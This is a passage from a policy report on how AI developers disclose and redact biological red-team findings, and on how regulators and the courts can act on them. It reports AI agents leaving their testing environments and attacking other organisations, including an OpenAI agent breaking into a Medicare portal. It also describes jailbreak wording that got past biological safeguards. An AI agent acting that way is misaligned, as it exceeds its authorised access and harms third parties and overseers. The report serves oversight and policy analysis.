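The developer in the example could divide its finding as follows, although SB 53 would not require it to publish everything in the middle column.

| Part of the finding | Public text | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model reached the developer's biological threshold, and how confident the developer is | The full argument for releasing the model anyway |
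| Pathogen and stage of work | "One stage of work on a known dangerous pathogen" | Their names |
| Biologists' scores | Number of biologists, average scores with and without the model, margin of error | Each person's score on each task |
| Tasks and marking | The type of task, who marked it, what the comparison group could use | The tasks and the marking scheme |
| Drawing out the model's ability | Testers used a version without safeguards, and for how long | The techniques they used |
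| Useful answers | None | Transcripts, in a separate file for a few named readers |
| Gap in the safeguards | Testers found a gap, and the developer closed it before release | The wording, how often it worked, and tests of variations |

The hardest decision is whether to publish the stage of work the model helped with. Naming it would help scientists judge how much the model's help matters, but it would also tell an attacker which part of the job to give to a model. A vague public description loses some scientific value, but officials can get the precise one from the annex.

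Until the developer fixes the gap in the safeguards, information about it should go only to officials, because even a sentence in public could encourage people to look for it. Once the developer has fixed its own model, it can disclose that a gap existed, but it should probably not describe the type of wording that got past the safeguards until rival developers have checked their models.

### Can outsiders check a redacted conclusion?

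Readers of a redacted report have to trust the developer about what it removed. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks found by outside testers and in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. It did not say whether the delay was a few days or several months. Outsiders also cannot tell whether "Threat variant 7" is a remote possibility or the most worrying of the eight.

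Redaction can also hide how much a developer has left out. The August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to thezvi, the review suggests that Anthropic had temporarily removed one incident entirely. That incident seems to concern the monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of its models, not biology. Anthropic also called the failures it described a "representative sample". thezvi viewed the report moderately favourably, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst.

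Supporters of redaction can reply that outsiders could not fully check the conclusion even with the whole text, because repeating the uplift trial would require willing participants and the model without its safeguards. Much of the information that makes a study credible is also safe to publish, such as the number of participants, the resources the comparison group had and the margin of error. Publishing these details lets readers spot a weak study without giving them any dangerous biology.

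This reply works only if developers redact no more than they need to. The developer decides what is too dangerous to publish, so it can also redact results that are merely embarrassing. SB 53 also allows redactions for trade secrets, which makes excessive redaction harder to police because a developer can withhold its test methods without claiming that they are dangerous.

### Can a bare conclusion help an attacker?

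The opposite worry is that even a well-redacted report reveals too much. If a developer announces that one of its models has reached a biological threshold, an attacker learns which model is worth trying to misuse. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to capable but poorly protected models. Anthropic's February report includes a table of which models have only the weaker safeguards, and gives test results for the most capable of them. Anthropic argues that these models would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them.

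If people can use a model only through the developer's own service, the risk that published results would help attackers seems modest. Attackers can already compare models by trying them or looking at general benchmarks, and a model that reaches a threshold usually gets stronger safeguards. If testers find a gap in the safeguards, the developer can close it for every user before publishing anything.

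The worry is more serious for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. Announcing that such a model gives real help with a weapon would point attackers to it. If the developer learns this before release, it can withhold the weights. After release, there is a good case for telling officials before the public so that they have some time to prepare, but the copies would remain in circulation.

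Keeping the conclusion secret has drawbacks too. Rival developers would not know to look for the same ability in their own models, and customers could not ask what the developer had done about it. Secrecy can also fail, because people will guess the reason if a company that normally publishes its biology scores leaves them out for one model.

### Reviewers who read the full text

An independent reviewer can read the full text and publish an opinion on it, including on whether the redactions were justified. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave all the redacted text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment on the redactions. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic limited redactions to text that would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It promised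 to show the removed text to some external reviewers and ask them to comment on the redactions.

METR (2026) has since reviewed the part of the February Risk Report about AI automating research. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another if Anthropic's final wording materially changed its opinions. For an earlier review, METR had read five passages that are missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. Readers can then see which conclusions they have to take on trust, and that someone outside Anthropic has seen the evidence for them.

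METR's review of the February report did not cover the biological sections. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, covers how reviewers are chosen, what access they get and what a review contains. But the Trust had not requested an external review of the August report, according to thezvi, even though Anthropic disclosed the classifier failure in that report.

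Outside review has limits. Reviewers depend on what the company shows them, so someone who read the full February report would probably not have found the 50,000 contractors. A useful review of the biology also needs biologists, and each one who reads the transcripts could leak them. The company could reduce that risk by letting reviewers read the transcripts only on its premises, as developers in Illinois will be able to require of their auditors from 2028.

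Officials could do part of this job where they have the full text. AI Office staff can compare a Model Report with its public summary and question a summary that is more reassuring than the evidence, although Measure 10.2 gives them no express role in approving removals. Cal OES cannot make this comparison because it sees only the published version. Under the five-year retention rule, California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would at least have a document to request when investigating a misleading statement.

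Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to restore a redacted passage once it is safe to publish. Lawmakers could add a review date for each redaction. The agreement for the protein data withheld at IBBIS has a similar provision for releasing material when the risk has subsided. In the example finding, the developer might then publish the wording of the bypass within a year, once other companies had fixed their models, and keep the transcripts secret for much longer.

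## Can the agencies that receive the reports judge them and act on them?

The EU AI Office has the most outside help and the strongest powers behind it of any agency that receives or might receive biological results. It has hired specialists to design biological tests, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers. By early December the Commission had only sent questions, and the ones about particular incidents concerned hacking by AI agents.

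### Who reads the reports

Cal OES coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and its Cybersecurity Integration Center handles reports under SB 53. The Cal OES page where developers submit these reports gives no staff numbers or budget and does not mention biologists. Computer security specialists are well suited to assess reports of stolen model weights, but they would struggle to judge how much a model's help with a pathogen matters. They will seldom have to make that judgment, because most biological red-team results never reach them.

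The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected companies' answers in 2024, had long experience surveying industry. It also licenses exports of some pathogens and laboratory equipment, so it probably had staff who understood part of the subject. But Biden's order gave most of the related technical work to NIST and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The Bureau also could not be sure how freely it could share the answers with other departments.

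CAISI is better equipped because its own staff test models. It has also paid for outside expertise. SecureBio (2026) mentions a CAISI award for biological evaluations, made before its European contract, but does not give the award's date or value. CAISI can probably ask informed questions about a developer's methods, but only when the developer agrees to testing.

The AI Office can draw on a wider group. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to recognise a model with systemic risk, and published studies covering measures such as computing power, capability and reach (JRC, 2025). The 60-member scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler,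 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office's main outside help on biology is a three-year contract.

### The AI Office's contract for biological tests

On February 2, 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, announced that it would lead a group helping the AI Office with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, names SecureBio as the specialist in biological threats and SaferAI as a specialist in modelling risk. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The group will:

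- hold workshops with the AI Office to develop threat scenarios and thresholds;
- bring existing tests together and help shape standard procedures for reporting these risks;
- red-team models to see how much they could help an attacker;
- brief the Commission regularly on new models, safeguards, incidents and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

SecureBio will supply tests it already has, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and design new ones for threats that current tests miss. It will also measure how human experts score and build software to run the tests the same way on every model. Officials need the expert scores to judge what a model's score means.

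FAR.AI's announcement does not give the contract's value, and the tasks it lists do not include reading developers' reports. AI Office staff would still have to interpret a Model Report themselves or ask the scientific panel for help, but they could compare it with independent test results.

The contract also gives the AI Office advisers who work closely with the companies it supervises. OpenAI let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. That experience is valuable because few organisations have examined frontier models without their safeguards. But if the AI Office asked SecureBio to check OpenAI's biological claims about that model, SecureBio would partly be checking its own work. The AI Office could give that job to Nemesys Insights, which also specialises in these threats.

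### Why the results are hard to judge

Even a trained virologist could struggle to compare two developers' reports, because the companies define danger differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes their definitions side by side:

- OpenAI's High level concerns meaningful help for novices in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind's level concerns help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm "at severe scale".
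- Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

In the example finding, the testers compared trained biologists who had the model with others who had today's internet. To decide whether the result counts as dangerous under any of these definitions, an official would have to guess how novices would have done, or how the comparison group would have done with the tools of 2021. The second guess matters because many search engines now include AI answers, and a study that allows them will find less uplift than one that does not.

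Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy also stopped specifying in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. There is a case for this, since a fixed pass mark can become useless as models improve and testers find better methods. But without one, an official cannot check a score against a rule and can assess only the company's reasoning. The EU Code calls for signatories to set measurable levels, so the AI Office has grounds to ask Anthropic for more definite criteria.

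Many of the results are scores on question sets that are marked automatically. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that such sets made up about 40% of the biological tests in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. Models soon score near the top of these sets, and the scores then no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Epoch AI concluded that the tests made the danger plausible but did not establish it. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the company could not rule the danger out.

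Biological capability is also harder to observe than cyber capability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that a model can find a software vulnerability and write the exploit, so its abilities have an immediate effect. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials and equipment and make the procedure work. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous ability to emerge gradually, with no clear line between safe and unsafe. Its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra fit this expectation, showing "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct jump. A developer's threshold reduces this gradual change to a yes or no, and an official who disagrees with the answer will rarely have one decisive result to cite.

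A report also describes a model at one moment. SecureBio now regularly repeats its BioTIER test, a set of 542 prompts that range from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics, on models from ten developers. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores hardly moved between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Because the change concerned harmless questions, it is not evidence of danger, but it does mean that a safeguard's behaviour can change after launch, and a report written at launch cannot include such a change.

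### What a laboratory trial can tell an official

Officials could interpret exam scores more easily if they knew how the scores related to success in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of the novices given AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages represent roughly four and five people.

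On a typical single task, people with models were an estimated 1.4 or so times as likely to succeed, with an uncertainty interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models having modestly reduced the chance of success, made no difference (a value of 1), or substantially increased it.

An official could easily read too much into the completion rates. So few people finished in either group that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if models more than triple the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 22%, but it could easily miss a model that doubled a novice's chances.

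If models made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as the estimate for single tasks suggests, and the steps were independent, they would make completing three steps about 2.7 times as likely. The completion rates show no sign of such a gain, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. The interval is also not comparable with the ratio of 2.8 at which Anthropic would have required stronger safeguards, because Anthropic's figure came from scores on written plans, while Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work.

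The trial gives an official a reason to doubt that a high exam score means novices can do the work. In mid-2025, nearly all the novices failed to finish, whatever help they had. The trial provides much less guidance about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer, and none about trained biologists, the people who benefited in the example finding. If a developer cited the trial as evidence that its new model was safe, the obvious reply would be to ask for a similar trial with that model, but that would probably take longer than the few weeks developers tend to leave between final testing and release.

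### GovAI's proposals for EU reports

On October 19, 2026, GovAI published recommendations by a group of experts in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* argues that current rules give developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk. It identifies three weaknesses:

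1. Officials cannot easily compare developers, because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.
2. Tests have concentrated on ordinary public release. Developers have paid less consistent attention to other arrangements, such as trusted access programmes, which give approved customers models with fewer restrictions.
3. Officials have little view of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological findings, before or after release.

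The nine recommendations fall under five priorities. Cases from the past two years and the example finding show the problems the recommendations are meant to address.

| GovAI's priority | A case where it would matter |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access | OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6, which answers more risky biology questions, to organisations it approves |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release | Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for 50,000 contractors for about a year |
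| Report how well safeguards work and how well they resist misuse | The testers in the example finding discovered a wording that got past the safeguards |
| Tie each capability threshold to a named response | Someone who reads that a model is "High" may not know what the developer must now do |
| Report uplift in a standard format | Only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts, to no shared standard |

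GovAI's earlier paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* gives more detail on the third priority. It recommends that developers report how well their safeguards perform on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless questions. Developers would report separately on each version of a model they offer, because two customers may get the same model with different safeguards. They would also specify how safeguards get stronger as uplift rises within a capability level, which would partly solve the problem of reducing a gradual danger to a yes or no.

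Naming a response for each threshold would probably help a small agency most. If a developer had promised to delay release until it met a set standard of protection, officials could check whether it had kept the promise without first settling how dangerous the model was. The developer would still choose the threshold and the response, and could choose lenient ones.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, makes a related objection to the whole system. She argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that come partly from the companies, including what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when testing can stop. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, so that developers would have to disclose them as choices but would still be free to make them. This would give the AI Office better questions to ask, but someone with biological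 knowledge would still have to judge the answers.

A standard format also has drawbacks. Developers could focus on what the form measures and neglect other dangers, and a form written for chatbots might not work well for AI agents that run biology experiments. GovAI also has an interest in the outcome because it is a subcontractor in the group helping the AI Office with reporting procedures. Its proposals are modest. Several describe how developers could meet requirements already in the Code, while others need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

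### What each government can do after a worrying report

Suppose the developer in the example reports its finding, an official concludes that the strengthened safeguards are not good enough, and the developer disagrees. The official's options depend on which agency received the report.

| | California | Commerce Department under the 2023 order | CAISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
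| Demand more evidence | Cal OES has no express power; the Attorney General could seek it in an investigation | Yes, through compulsory survey questions | Only by agreement | Yes |
| Test the model | No | No | Only by agreement | Yes |
| Stop or restrict release | No | No | No | Yes |
| Punish the developer | Civil penalties for breaking SB 53 | Criminal penalties for refusing to answer | No | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

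California has one indirect way to act. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer promised in its framework not to release a model until its safeguards had passed a certain test, releasing it anyway would be a violation. But the penalty would come after the release, it would be small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and a developer could avoid it by promising less.

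Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to supply documents and other information. If these are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. Article 93 then lets it ask the developer to strengthen its safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them. It can also accept a developer's own promises and make them binding.

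For the example finding, the Commission could therefore ask for the missing transcripts, have specialists repeat the test, and require better safeguards as a condition of keeping the model on sale in Europe. It could do little for countries outside the EU. If the developer had published the weights, a recall would not remove the copies people already had.

It is reasonable to question whether an agency that may lack the biologists to judge a release should have the power to stop it. A mistaken halt would keep a useful model from vaccine researchers, and officials who fear blame for an attack might be too cautious. Information alone can also lead to action, as when OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio, which has no legal powers over the company, reported the problem. That worked because OpenAI agreed there was something to fix. If a developer disputes the danger,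 an American agency can do little under these rules except try to persuade it.

### How far the EU has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, a Saturday. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler also says that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

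Attention then turned to the summer's hacking incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, met the scientific panel on October 9. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of enforcement. The AI Office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe.

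Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts the contact in October, but Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had sent the questions about incidents the previous Friday. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* counts two requests to each company, which may explain the difference, and reports that their answers arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not fined anyone, and a spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

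The case concerns cyberattacks, but it shows two difficulties that would also affect biological reports. The first is incomplete information. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. An agency that first learns of a biological danger from the press loses much of the benefit of confidential reporting.

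The other difficulty is legal. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

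Under the official's position, the Commission might have no power to act on a dangerous biological result until the model is released, because the result affects no market while the model stays inside the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among the new powers, but a developer could challenge an evaluation at that stage by citing the exemption. Bloomberg's alternative argument would be more useful to the Commission because it would let officials ask whether the developer had properly assessed the danger while the model was still in the laboratory.

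Virkkunen said that the risks were currently concentrated in cybersecurity, but warned that terrorists might in future use powerful models to develop biological weapons, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. She also said that a company should not put a system on the market that it considers very dangerous. A developer that rated its model High for biology would reply that the rating describes the model without its safeguards, while customers get a protected version. The Commission has not yet had to decide publicly whether it accepts that argument.

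The Commission's methods have so far been slow compared with the pace of releases. The companies' answers arrived three months after the first requests for information and more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face in July, although the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first few weeks. SecureBio began testing GPT-6.2 Astra only 22 days before OpenAI released it. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier companies, which would let officials see results as testers produced them. Such a team could have learned of the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra in October, while OpenAI was still deciding what to release, if it had included someone who could recognise a biological problem.

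## Will developers report candidly when a report can be used against them?

Developers will probably write more guarded reports if regulators and plaintiffs can use them as evidence. Aviation and cybersecurity law both address this by protecting those who report. Such protection removes a reason to withhold results, but a company may still prefer not to run a test that could produce bad ones unless there is some penalty for not testing.

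### What a candid report can lead to

If the developer in the example finding described it fully, the report could contribute to:

- a fine, if it showed that the developer had broken a safety rule;
- a penalty for a false statement, if it contradicted what the developer had told the public;
- a demand for the report itself in a lawsuit;
- a negligence claim, because it would show that the developer knew of the danger;
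- a suit by investors who had relied on more reassuring statements.

California's fines are modest, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, a tenth of what an earlier version of the bill allowed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to follow its own safety framework. The law also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

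A truthful report could be the best evidence that a developer ignored its framework. Anthropic admitted that its biological classifiers were off for contractors for about a year, and a disclosure like that could help the Attorney General if a company's framework had promised otherwise. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect a developer that mistakenly reported sound safeguards before its testers found a gap. The exemption would not excuse a violation that the developer described accurately.

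SB 53 also does not keep reports out of court, and it preserves existing rights and remedies, so victims can still sue.

In the EU, the Commission can fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can also fine those that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, so guarded answers are risky too. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice.

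The European Commission says in its FAQ that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that they benefit from "increased trust". If a signatory does not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will treat it as acting in good faith and work with it. Companies that have not signed may face more requests for information and for access to their models. But this leniency was meant for companies that needed time to adapt after the Code was published in July 2025, so it offers little protection to a signatory whose Model Report reveals a long-standing breach in late 2026.

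The AI Office's duty of confidentiality does not stop the European Commission from using a report against the developer that sent it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for fines, allows the Commission to use information it needs to prove an infringement. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. In urgent cases it can also order a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health. A developer about to release a model might fear that order more than a fine.

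### Lawsuits by victims and investors

A victim who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. Internal test results can prove that the company foresaw the danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and Ford had sold the car anyway.

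The example finding would help both sides in such a case. It shows that the developer knew its model could assist with a dangerous pathogen, but also that the developer looked for a gap in the safeguards and closed it before release. A jury might think worse of a developer that never tested.

A company can have its lawyers commission sensitive tests, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results out of court. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, and most US federal appeals courts hold that a company waives it by voluntarily giving a privileged document to a government agency. A developer that sent a privileged analysis to CAISI might therefore also have to give it to a victim's family that sued.

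Investors can also sue if a company misled them about something important and they lost money when the truth emerged. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, but that half-truths can. If a developer told officials about a serious gap in its safeguards but told the public they were strong, the confidential report would help investors show that the public statement was a half-truth.

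### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency is looking at unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). For a first offence of this kind, the FTC can usually obtain only an order, with fines if the company later breaks it.

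By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards and for marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Engadget also reported that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

The incidents behind the probe involved AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, but a demand for documents about safeguards might also cover records of a biological classifier that failed. Investigators looking for deception can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff wrote down, and a candid internal report makes that easier.

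The companies had disclosed many of these incidents themselves, but that gave them no immunity. OpenAI's September disclosures cannot have started the FTC's investigation, which had been under way for months by the end of that month, according to the press account cited in the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

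### A worked example of the incentive to test

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run one more biological test before a release. The numbers are invented, and each unit could represent a million dollars.

- The test costs 1.
- There is a 30% chance that it produces a bad finding.
- A bad finding brings the developer a benefit of 2, because it can fix the problem early.
- If others can use the report as evidence, a bad finding also brings a legal cost of 10. This is an average, and could represent a 2% chance of losing 500.

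If the report can be used as evidence, the expected value of testing is −1 + 0.3 × (2 − 10) = −3.4. If the law protects the report, it is −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4.

| Choice | No penalty for skipping the test | Penalty of 1 for skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| Test, without protection | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Test, with protection | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Skip the test | 0 | −1 |

Protection raises the value of testing by 3, but the developer still does better by skipping the test, because the early fix is worth only 0.6 to it on average, less than the test costs. Much of the benefit goes to others, such as people an attacker might have harmed.

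A penalty of 1 for skipping the test leads the developer to test only if its report is protected. Testing then yields −0.4, compared with −1 for skipping. Without protection, testing yields −3.4, so the developer skips the test and accepts the penalty. To make the developer test, the penalty must exceed 0.4 if the government protects reports and 3.4 if it doesn't.

Partial protection can be enough. With a penalty of 1, testing is the better choice as long as the legal cost of a bad finding is below 2.

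The example leaves out the legal risk of not testing. If an attack happened, victims could argue that a careful developer would have run the test. If that risk had an expected cost of 1, it would have the same effect as the penalty in the table. The example also assumes that developers report what they find when they test. A developer that fixed the problem and told nobody could gain the benefit of 2 and avoid the legal cost unless the records came out, so a duty to test would need to come with a duty to report the results.

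### Aviation safety reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of aviation close calls in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, contact the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove the names.

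The FAA may not use safety reports made to NASA to punish anyone, except where the reports concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, was the pilot's first in five years, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

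The system has collected more than two million reports, which suggests that people will volunteer their mistakes on these terms, although the total does not show how many mistakes go unreported. The system combines both parts of the worked example, since a pilot who stays silent still risks a suspension if the FAA finds out.

An AI scheme could also separate the body that receives reports from the body that punishes. CAISI is already in a similar position to NASA, because it tests models but cannot fine anyone. Anonymity would be much harder to copy. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that a new model had given trained biologists a great deal of help would identify its maker almost immediately.

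Aviation safety reports have less certain protection in lawsuits. Some airlines run programmes with the FAA in which pilots report safety problems. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge in Florida gave such reports a limited privilege against disclosure, but another federal judge refused to do so after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky. The programmes continued anyway, which is some evidence that pilots care more about their licences than about lawsuits against their employers. A frontier developer would have more reason to worry about lawsuits because it would be the defendant.

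### Sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, or ways to defend against one, with the government and each other. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026), the Act limits their liability for sharing, exempts the information from FOIA, and lets them keep their legal privileges. It also restricts how regulators may use the information.

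The Act protects the sharing of information but not the conduct it reveals. A company that reports how an intruder got in can still be sued over the weak security that made the intrusion possible. For the example finding, the wording that got past the safeguards might count as a method of defeating a security control, which the Act covers. The Act would not cover the biologists' scores, and neither would the similar protection for voluntarily submitted infrastructure information.

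Congress has let the Act lapse twice, first on September 30, 2025, and again briefly in early 2026. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February renewal was retroactive to the original expiry date. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but they could not have counted on it at the time. The Act still protects information shared before a lapse.

As of early November 2026, the Act was due to expire again on December 11, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035, but the Senate version was still stalled. Senator Rand Paul has held up a long extension because he wants changes that address his free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).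 He also blocked the quick renewal of the chemical security programme in 2023.

It is hard to tell how much sharing the Act causes. The 35 business associations that want the extension argue that companies share quickly because the Act gives them legal certainty, but their members also benefit from its limits on liability. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the volume of threat data shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. This was largely because one major contributor, a federal agency, stopped sharing. The liability protection had not changed, so it was evidently not enough to keep up the volume of sharing.

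### When protection shelters negligence

Suppose the developer in the example reported the gap in its safeguards, released the model without closing it, and an attacker then used the same wording. If no court could see the report, the victims might lose their best evidence.

Airlines can also avoid fines by reporting their own violations, but this can go wrong. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the aircraft keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights before Southwest had inspected them all. Six of them had cracks. FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. The programme's rules required an airline to stop a violation as soon as it found it, so poor enforcement was partly to blame. Insiders exposed the failure, and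 employees can be a check on AI companies too.

Supporters of protection can reply that a law could bar plaintiffs and regulators from using the report itself while letting them prove negligence from other evidence. After an airline crash, investigators can often learn what happened from wreckage, flight recorders and radar data, without anyone's confession. But nearly all the evidence of what a developer knew about a biological red-team result is in its own test records. If the law protected only the copy sent to officials, victims could demand the originals and the legal cost would hardly fall. Protecting the originals too would make the objection about negligence much stronger.

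The law could address this problem by protecting both the report and the test records only if the developer reported within a set time, told the whole truth and closed the gap before release. In the worked example, a careful developer might then expect a legal cost of 1 instead of 10. Testing would be worth −1 + 0.3 × (2 − 1) = −0.7, which is better than paying a penalty of 1. A developer that expected to break the conditions would face the full legal cost of 10, and would prefer to skip the test unless the penalty for skipping it was above 3.4.

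### OpenAI's late disclosure to Australia

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages, which the government released in November, that show how slowly the news travelled.

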